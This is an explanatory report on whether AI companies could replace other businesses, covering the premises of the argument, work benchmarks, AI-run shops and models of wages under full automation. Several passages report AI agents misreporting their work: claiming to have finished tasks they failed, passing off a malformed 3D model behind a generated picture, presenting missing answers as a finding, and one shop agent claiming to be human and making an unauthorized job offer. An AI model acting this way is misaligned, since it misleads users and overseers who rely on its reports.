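# If AI could do all human work, would AI companies replace other businesses too?

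## The argument and the terms it uses

AI companies are firms that develop and own leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money chiefly from people and firms that buy subscriptions, or that connect their own software to a model and pay for the amount of text it processes. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calls this "selling access". A client business is a firm that buys access to make its own product or service, such as a law firm that drafts contracts with a model or a drug maker that uses one to look for new compounds.

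As AI models improved, client businesses began to wonder whether their suppliers might also compete with them. In July 2026 the news site Semafor reported that someone at a venture-capital event had asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why customers should trust the company not to steal their business. Mohiuddin called the question fair, since Anthropic both builds models and sells applications that run on them, but said the company was not trying to replace anyone's market. Semafor saw the real issue as whether AI companies can earn more by helping the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell draft contracts, the architects Gensler draw up plans and Pfizer discover drugs, or by doing all of that work themselves.

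One answer is that AI companies will eventually replace other businesses. If AI can do every job, businesses will no longer need workers, and an AI company could run a business without its present owners.

### Six premises and two conclusions

Stated in full, the argument needs rather more than capable AI.

1. **AI can do all the work of a business more cheaply than people can.** If this held in every business, the economy would have reached full automation, a state in which machines can do every task in production at a cost no higher than a human's. "All the work" includes physical work, so the premise covers robots as well as software.
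2. **A business has nothing else that the AI's owner could not supply.** Most firms have more than a workforce. Economists use the term complementary assets for what a firm needs besides a technology in order to profit from it, such as plant, licences, a brand and distribution.
3. **The owner earns more by using the AI than by selling it.** Being able to run a law practice is no reason to run one if selling AI to every law practice pays better.
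4. **No rival supplier offers comparable AI.** Otherwise a client business could buy elsewhere, or use an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run.
5. **One organisation can manage many industries.** The argument concerns businesses in general, so the same company would have to run hospitals, banks and architects' offices at once.
6. **Neither law nor client businesses can stop it.** Competition authorities, licensing rules and the customers' own countermeasures all have to fail.

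The conclusions drawn from these premises are that AI companies replace other businesses and that the owners of AI companies collect most of the income in the economy.

The two conclusions often appear together, but either could be true alone. If two AI companies moved into legal work and undercut each other until contracts cost almost nothing, they would replace the law firms, but most of the gain would go to people who need contracts. If a single AI company instead charged every existing law firm a fee that took all the firm's profit, its owners would grow very rich without replacing the firms. This second case does not depend on premise 3, that using AI pays better than selling it, or on premise 5, that one organisation can manage many industries, but it depends heavily on premise 4, that the company has no comparable rival.

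"How much of the work of a business AI can do" covers the evidence on premise 1, and "Wages and capital income when machines can do every job" covers what would happen to pay if that premise were true. The report discusses premise 2 in "What a business has besides its workers", premise 3 in "Whether an AI company earns more by selling AI or by using it", premise 4 in "Whether one AI supplier can stay ahead of the others", premise 5 in "How large a company run by AI could grow", and premise 6 in "How an AI supplier can hold back customers it competes with". "Where AI companies have entered their customers' markets" compares the six premises as a whole with the record so far, and "What the argument establishes and what it does not" returns to the two conclusions.

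### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument are older than ChatGPT. OpenAI stated an early form of the second conclusion in 2019, before it had sold anything, when it set up a company that capped what investors and employees could receive. In the announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them.

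In May of that year, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company planned to make money. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) recounts that Altman had no idea. OpenAI had given investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them they could laugh, but he actually believed this would happen. Merchant takes the remark as evidence that OpenAI had no business model, which is surely right. Altman didn't mention taking over other firms, but his answer implies that the owner of such a system would use it to make money for itself, and later writers built on that idea.

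In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name "fully general tech company" to the kind of firm the argument requires. Such a company could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. Critch expected the first to appear between 2027 and 2033. The definition depends only on ability, so a company that held back to avoid regulators would still qualify. It therefore covers the argument's premises about what AI and its owner can do, but leaves open whether using that ability would be profitable.

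Elon Musk applied the idea to one industry, software. In August 2025, NDTV reported, Musk announced a venture called Macrohard within the AI company xAI. He reasoned that firms like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, so "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI". Musk later said the system could in principle emulate "the function of entire companies", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Unveils “Macrohard,” an AI Built to Replace Software Companies*. His reasoning does not cover a hospital or a car maker, which must do physical work.

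By 2026 the motive had changed from ambition to the question of how AI companies would ever start making money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel included this in a contest offering $20,000 in prizes for short essays on open questions about AI. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel (2026) wrote that a single model may earn back its training cost, but its developer must immediately train a bigger one or lose the income after about three months. If progress slowed, cheap open models would catch up and reduce developers' profit margins.

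Two of the replies made the argument at length. In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, posted in May, Abramovitch (2026) proposed that besides selling more or spending less, AI companies could start internal businesses and let them use the companies' models, because an advantage is worth less once others share it.

The other reply, the strongest version in circulation, comes from *The Last Company* by the anonymous blogger catboosted. The blogger expects AI companies to build models three to five times as capable as Mythos, a line of Anthropic models, and then to choose between selling them as before and keeping them to compete with everyone else. The essay's main illustration is an imagined "Anthropic General Hospital", designed from scratch around AI, with records software that holds each patient's full history and an AI adviser for every practitioner. catboosted doubts that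 patients who had been through the usual muddle over appointments and bills would stay loyal to their old hospital, and sees no reason why Anthropic would not open such a hospital, along with laboratories and a bank.

The AI company uses the same method in each industry. It picks a sector where starting a business is cheap, builds a new firm or, if competition law allows, buys an existing one, and uses AI for all the knowledge work the firm would otherwise pay for. In reply to Patel, catboosted says "They expand and become private equity firms", meaning firms that buy whole companies to run them more profitably.

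The essay offers little evidence, as catboosted acknowledges. Andon Labs, a startup that works on organisations without human staff, has had Anthropic's Claude run a vending machine and then a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Neither was a major commercial success. catboosted attributes this to the model's limited intelligence and predicts that a much better model would almost certainly turn a profit.

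The essay also lists risks to the AI company. Catboosted ranks as most serious the risk that departing researchers could take its secrets to a rival. Regulators and competition law come next, though a superhuman AI lawyer might stall the courts for long enough. Distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers, ranks lower, provided the company never releases the model. The essay's recommended precautions include giving shares to the people who hold the most important secrets, so that they stay, and entering markets quietly through businesses with no visible link to the AI company. These precautions are meant to make premises 4 and 6 true, so by recommending them catboosted accepts that the premises might be false. The essay's claim is also narrower than premise 1, since it concerns knowledge work and the hospital it imagines still has human practitioners.

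In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* made a milder version of the argument, that AI companies might withhold their best models and sell only the products they build with them. In this account, a company far ahead of its rivals would do best to sell its models at a high markup. But if its lead were narrow and competition were driving prices down, it might do better to use its best model to make products that others cannot yet match. That week, Altman disavowed the idea. He told an interviewer, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentration of power with AI terrifying.

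### Three ways to replace a business

People who say that AI companies will "replace" other businesses may have any of three things in mind.

Displacement means taking a business's customers. Anthropic has launched products for law firms and design firms, and Semafor says the main losers are software companies that already sold to those firms, such as Harvey in law and Figma in design. The law firms remain customers. Losing customers does not necessarily put a software company out of business. Harvey's president said in the same month that the amount of text its platform processed had risen fourteenfold in half a year.

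In extraction, the AI company lets the other business keep operating and takes its profit through fees. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, gave the clearest statement of intent in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), writing that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created". The Information reported that Friar, speaking at Davos, gave the example of OpenAI taking a licence to a drug that someone had discovered with its technology. Altman spoke in February of paying a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but said that OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). Kevin Weil of OpenAI had already played the plan down, saying in The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*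 that any such arrangement would be a bespoke agreement with a large organisation and "not something we're doing today". In early 2026, extraction of this kind was a proposal. A modest royalty would in any case leave the drug maker most of its profit, whereas the argument depends on fees large enough to take nearly all of it.

Acquisition means buying the business. Peterson cites Anthropic's purchase of the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio in spring 2026 for a reported $400 million. An AI company can also buy part of a business, as OpenAI did when it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. A minority stake brings a share of any distributions or of the gain on a sale, but it doesn't directly bring in any of the firm's revenue.

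Existing owners may lose everything under displacement, while under extraction they keep a firm that earns them little. If an owner sells at a price that reflects what the firm would have earned, the AI company gains control of the business without gaining much wealth at the owner's expense.

### Wages, profit, rent and marginal cost

Labour is human work. Capital is everything else used in production, such as machines, buildings, chips and software, though land counts separately where its fixed supply matters. The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive as wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners as returns on what they own. Economists call these fractions factor shares.

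A hypothetical law practice shows how the terms relate. It sells $10 million of work a year, pays $6 million in wages and $2 million for supplies and premises, and leaves its owners $2 million. Then AI becomes able to do all of the work, and running the AI costs the AI company $1 million a year.

| Millions of dollars a year | Clients pay | Wages | Supplies and premises | AI fee | Left for the owners |
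|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI does the work for a low fee | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| The AI company raises its fee | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The fee is low and rival practices cut prices | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The workers lose $6 million in every case with AI. Of that, $1 million pays for running the AI. The other $5 million goes to the practice's owners, the AI company or the clients, depending on who faces competition.

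Profit, shown in the last column of the table, is what remains of revenue after costs. A company can have large sales and still lose money. According to figures Peterson collected, Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 but an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. The owner of the resource earns it because the resource is scarce. If $2 million is just enough to keep the owners of the practice from closing it and investing elsewhere, the extra $5 million in the second row is rent. They can keep it only while something prevents other practices from doing the same work for less. In the third row, the AI company collects the rent, because it charges $6 million for a service that costs $1 million to run.

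Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Training an AI model is expensive, but after that each answer costs only the computing needed to produce it, which is called inference. *Unit economics vs the singularity* therefore treats the cost of inference as the marginal cost of AI. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI could deliver useful work at cents per million tokens (words or fragments of words).

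The gap between a small marginal cost and a large training bill matters because suppliers offering the same thing undercut one another to win customers until the price is close to marginal cost. Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that if several companies had equally general systems, the gains would go to the firms using them, and a supplier could keep a share only through market power or control of something scarce. Those firms might in turn have to pass the gains on to their own customers, as the practice does in the last row.

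The table also separates two shifts of income that discussions of AI often treat as one. Between the first row and the second, income moves from labour to capital. Between the second and the third, it moves between owners, from the partners in the practice to the shareholders of the AI company. If the AI company employs few people, the second shift does not change the national capital share, because the fee and the partners' profit are both returns on ownership. A falling labour share would therefore not be evidence for or against AI companies taking over the profits of other businesses.

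## How much of the work of a business AI can do

Premise 1 holds that AI can do all the work of a business more cheaply than people can. Many owners would welcome that. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist, believes that companies never wanted to pay people and did so only because nothing else could do the work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*). Whether AI can now do the work more cheaply than people depends on how much of the work is included and what the AI costs.

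### From one task to the whole economy

Automation comes in degrees. The smallest unit is a task, such as drawing a chart from a table of figures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, now partly automates its basic charts because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. A job is a bundle of tasks, so automating a chart does not automate the job of the designer who used to draw it. To automate a firm, AI has to take over every job in it, including the manual ones. Full automation means doing this in every firm.

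Even if AI can do most tasks, it may not be able to do most jobs, or all the work of a firm, because a single task it can't do still requires a person. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and AI can do 90% of tasks, spread at random across jobs. It can then fully do about 35% of jobs (0.9 to the power of 10). In a firm with ten such jobs, the chance that AI can do all the work is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9 to the power of 100). In reality, an AI that can write one kind of letter can probably write another, so the tasks it can do are not spread at random and the true odds are better.

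In a ten-person company that installs kitchens, one person might fit the kitchens while the other nine handle sales, design, estimates, purchasing, scheduling, bookkeeping, marketing, complaints and management. If each earns $60,000 and AI takes over the nine office roles, the wage bill falls from $600,000 to $60,000. The company still cannot install a kitchen when the fitter is ill. It also has to find a second fitter to take on twice the work, however much AI it buys.

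An AI company that wanted this business would have to recruit fitters in the same labour market as the present owner, and its model would not help it much with that. A fitter could also buy AI for the other nine roles and set up alone. So automating nine of the ten roles makes the business easier for anyone to run, without giving the AI company much of an advantage in taking it over.

The tenth role could be manual work, but it could also be catching mistakes in the other nine, or signing documents that the law requires a person to sign.

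Price also matters, because an owner has no reason to replace a worker with an AI that does the same job for twice the wage. Ben Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, told Lichtenberg that AI workers are "so much cheaper" that slightly worse work doesn't matter. That is probably right for short, routine pieces of writing, but the strongest models are less of a bargain on long tasks. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites independent tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is very little for an analysis that would take a lawyer a day, but far too much for filling in a form. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

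### Shops with an AI in charge

The most direct test is to give an AI a business to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge, some stacked baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, chat with employees and write to Andon Labs for restocks. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

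In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), the business did much better. Claudius now ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software to track customers, a record of what each item had cost and a browser to compare suppliers. A second agent designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and a third, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

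Anthropic suspected that the shop made money in spite of Seymour Cash, its AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was to have Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

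According to catboosted, the model's intelligence was the main limit on these experiments. The second phase used more intelligent models and did better, but Anthropic changed the instructions, tools and staffing at the same time. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore tell how much each change contributed. The results fit catboosted's explanation and the view that a shop needs sensible procedures, which in this case people wrote, equally well.

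People also remained available for emergencies. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. It believed one employee's unsupported account of a vote and announced that another employee had become chief executive. Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything, and humans delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

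Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which models manage a vending business. According to IntuitionLabs, some models build up substantial net worth over a simulated year. But a simulation doesn't require anyone to do physical work, such as carrying boxes, and Anthropic says such tests "only get you so far".

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened its San Francisco shop, which has real overheads. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes how Luna chose the stock of games, tote bags and household goods and set the prices. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon's explanation that Luna "knew that she needed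 them". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

Luna muddled the employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It forecast a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Andon was running cafés in the same way, with a lead agent directing others that handled purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Andon's Lukas Petersson accurately describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Andon automated only the manager's job and still employs shop assistants. Even a very profitable Andon Market would not prove premise 1, because its owner would still be paying people to work on the shop floor.

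### Tests on work that people were paid to do

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers far more trades than shopkeeping, using projects that freelancers had already completed for money. Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, collected work from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

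At the benchmark's launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise probably comes from changes in how the agents were run. The first agents had a budget of $30 a project. Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work until the work passed review or the money ran out.

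If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158), compared with the freelancers' average of $632.60. The model's actual cost per acceptable result was lower because most projects finished under the cap, but this estimate leaves out the wages of whoever has to separate the acceptable results from the rest. A client who knew in advance which projects the model could manage would pay at most $150 for each, so the saving depends a good deal on knowing where the model fails.

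Measuring how much of this work AI can do still takes people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, but human evaluators had found 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model.

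Agents are also bad at reporting their own failures. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office workflows across several applications, gives figures for some models from earlier in 2026. The agent said it had finished the task in 72% of failures by Claude Opus, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini. A company with no employees would need another way to catch such errors, or its customers would have to find them.

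Other tests of professional work give very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 55 sub-industries. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents must handle changing duties while following an organisation's rules. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers fields chosen because strong AI could earn the most in them, such as chip design and trading.

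| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour workdays | 69.6% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx | Hard tasks in eleven valuable fields | 12% (at its launch in November 2026) |

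None of these scores measures the share of office work that AI can do. Test designers choose how hard to make each test, and a test that every model passed would be of little use to them. The score on a single test also depends heavily on what counts as success. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit, but it fully passed fewer than half the tasks.

The tasks also tend to come with the preparatory work already done. Epoch AI describes a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, in which an account manager at a medical-equipment maker must send a prospective client a quote. The client's request and the price list are provided. In a real firm, someone first has to win the client's interest and make sure the prices are up to date.

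### Epoch's own jobs, and the exception of software

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real workplace, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work that ranged from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

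Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was studying that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

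Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to supervise themselves.

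Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. That matters because firms buy contractors' work every day. Epoch is also a single research organisation with exacting standards, and an employer with simpler needs might have accepted more of the AI work.

In software, by contrast, agents now often finish projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on its own practical work and counted it among a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". If AI had a general level of ability that ran out when a task got too long, it would be hard to explain why agents can finish such projects when a model can't plan a small experiment.

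The Remote Labor Index suggests that the time a task takes people is the wrong measure of whether AI can do it, since models do not fail more often on projects that took people longer. They can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A likelier explanation for the gap is that programs are easy to check. An agent can run its code, see the error and try again, but it has no such test for whether a chart is cluttered. Epoch's results fit this, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that called for judgement.

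The lead is uneven even in software. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their hard professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. Writing code is also only part of a software company's work, since the company has to decide what to build and persuade people to buy it.

### Physical work

The tests of office work leave out physical jobs, such as fitting kitchens and nursing patients. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He adds that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

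Factory robots already weld car doors, but a shop or a building firm needs a machine that can do assorted jobs in places nobody designed for it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the most recent figures. Playground sells evaluations of robot software and ranks robot-control programs by their results on many benchmarks. In RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees.

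Most of that cost comes from failed attempts. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs roughly $12, but nine in ten fail. The fees don't include the cost of the robot. A person paid $24 an hour who needed five minutes for the same task would cost $2.

Robots are nevertheless improving quickly. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025 and counts the tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time. An 80% success rate would be poor for a person who stacks shelves, but the share of tasks that meet this standard rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Robots made no measurable progress on delicate work during that year but made large gains afterwards.

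The new leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are general models that control a robot by writing code for it. They have overtaken every program built specially for robots. Playground believes AI companies have begun training their models to control robots, though its public results cannot confirm that this is why they lead. If that continues, an AI company may not need a robotics specialist's software to move into physical trades, though it would still need the robots.

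### What would establish the premise

Premise 1 is false as a general claim about businesses in December 2026. AI does many tasks to a professional standard and, in programming, a large part of some people's jobs. But in the shops and cafés that AI has managed, people have done the physical work, and at Anthropic they also had to step in when the AI made mistakes.

Higher scores on current tests would not be enough to change this conclusion. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out physical labour, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to run a freelancer's business.

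Better evidence would be an ordinary company that pays rent, serves strangers (some of them dishonest) and operates for a year or more with no human work at all. Work by outside contractors would count as human work, because a company that pays people to make its deliveries and settle its disputes has not automated those tasks. The AI-run company's costs, including computing, machines and the damage done by errors, would have to be lower than those of a competitor with employees. One such company would prove the premise only for its own trade, since a software maker could pass this test without robots, while catboosted's Anthropic General Hospital would need them.

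## Wages and capital income when machines can do every job

No AI can yet do all the work of a business, so the rest of the argument has to assume that premise 1 will one day be true. Economists have modelled that case in some detail. In most of their models, workers end up with a small share of national income, but their pay can still be good if that income is very large.

### The labour share and the wage

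Most of this work starts from one formula for what an economy can produce:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on capital. The number r, at most 1, sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually restate r as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. When the elasticity is below 1, firms mostly need capital and labour together, as with hammers and the workers who use them.

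To get from output to incomes, economists assume competitive markets, in which firms pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output. One more unit of capital adds a(Y/K)^(1−r). Multiplying that by K gives the total income of capital owners, and dividing by Y gives their share:

capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Workers get the rest, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is a/(1 − a) times (K/L)^r. More capital per worker lowers this ratio if r is negative (an elasticity below 1) and raises it if r is positive (an elasticity above 1). If the elasticity is exactly 1, the two shares stay the same.

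With a = 1/3, one unit of capital and one of labour produce an output of 1 at any elasticity. The wage is 0.67, and owners receive a third of all income. In this example, capital then grows to 100 units while the workforce and the technology stay the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.00007 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.64 | 3.09 | 0.015 | 33% |
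| 2 | 16 | 2.67 | 0.13 | 83% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, going from one machine to a hundred reduces total capital income from 0.33 to less than 0.01, because there aren't enough workers to use the machines and the return on each collapses. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase cuts the workers' share of income from 67% to 17%, but the wage quadruples because total output rises from 1 to 16.

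A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that wages are falling. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model where production uses ordinary capital as well as AI and labour. Adding AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity is above about 3. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero likewise describes an AI investment boom that leaves workers with higher wages but a smaller share of income.

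Past economies look most like the top row. According to Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarcer input. The review's estimates are less reliable than their number suggests, however. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of an economy, and that much of the measured rise in the capital share may reflect housing and the margins firms charge above cost.

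### When a machine can do the same work

The bottom row of the table applies to full automation. With r = 1, the formula becomes Y = aK + (1 − a)L. A worker adds 0.67 to output, and so do two units of capital, however much of either the economy already has. No firm would therefore pay a worker more than it costs to rent two units of capital. In general, the wage cannot exceed the cost of a machine that does the same work. If a machine costing $15,000 a year can do everything a bookkeeper earning $60,000 does, the bookkeeper can ask for at most $15,000, unless the employer prefers a person.

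More capital never lowers the wage in this formula, but a change in what capital can do may lower it a lot. Comparing rows gives a rough idea of how automation affects an economy that already has plenty of capital. Moving from an elasticity of 1 to perfect substitution raises output from 4.64 to 34 and cuts the wage from 3.09 to 0.67.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, showed how an economy might get from one row to the other. In their model, production consists of small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a limit that rises over time. Output needs all the tasks, so doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Even so, capital and labour become perfect substitutes once machines can do everything. Historical estimates of the elasticity come from economies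 where machines could do only part of the work, so they are a poor guide to full automation.

In the kitchen company described earlier, AI does the sales, design and bookkeeping while a person still fits the kitchens. Cheaper office work means lower prices and more orders, so fitters become scarce and their pay rises. When a robot can fit kitchens too, fitters' pay falls to what the robot costs. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also rise and then fall.

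Wages start to fall before machines can do everything. Suppose there is ten times as much capital as labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of any task both can do. As automation advances, capital has to cover more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%, workers are as plentiful in their remaining tasks as machines are in theirs. Beyond that point, some workers have to compete with machines and are paid only what it costs to use a machine for the same work. In Korinek and Suh's numerical example, where tasks depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages drop by roughly 85%. Pay could therefore collapse while premise 1 was still false and every firm still needed a few people.

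New capital can prevent this if it arrives fast enough to make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the race between automation and capital accumulation.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
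| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Most disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's illustration, output grows by 18% a year after full automation while wages stay flat. The 18% figure depends on the productivity and saving behaviour they chose, so the general pattern of rising output and flat wages is more reliable than the exact growth rate.

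Their model also shows when capital would end up with nearly all income even if some tasks always remain for people. If those tasks disappear faster than capital can grow in the long run (18% a year with their numbers), wages fall to the machine level and the labour share goes to zero. If they disappear more slowly, wages rise forever. If they disappear at between 9% and 18% a year, the labour share approaches 100%, because capital grows faster than the remaining work is automated and people become the bottleneck for all production.

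Limited supplies of land and minerals make workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh added to their model an input in fixed supply that earns a tenth of income, wages peaked after about ten years and then fell, even in the business-as-usual scenario. This happened because the fixed input slowed capital growth while automation continued.

### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most exact answer to what a person would earn in a fully automated economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing, with machines for the physical part, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which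 doesn't and may include crafts and hospitality.

AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, an hour of a person's work is worth the computing it saves. If the computing needed to replicate that hour rents for $3, the wage is $3. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but they earn less than the cost of automating it, or firms would automate it. Total output grows with the supply of computing while the wage does not, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

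Restrepo's figures suggest full automation could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computing capacity, based on a 2023 estimate, at about 10^21, which equals 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, a shortage of chips would hold back full automation long after someone had worked out how to do it. In the very long run, capacity might reach 10^54 operations a second, vastly more than that of all human brains combined.

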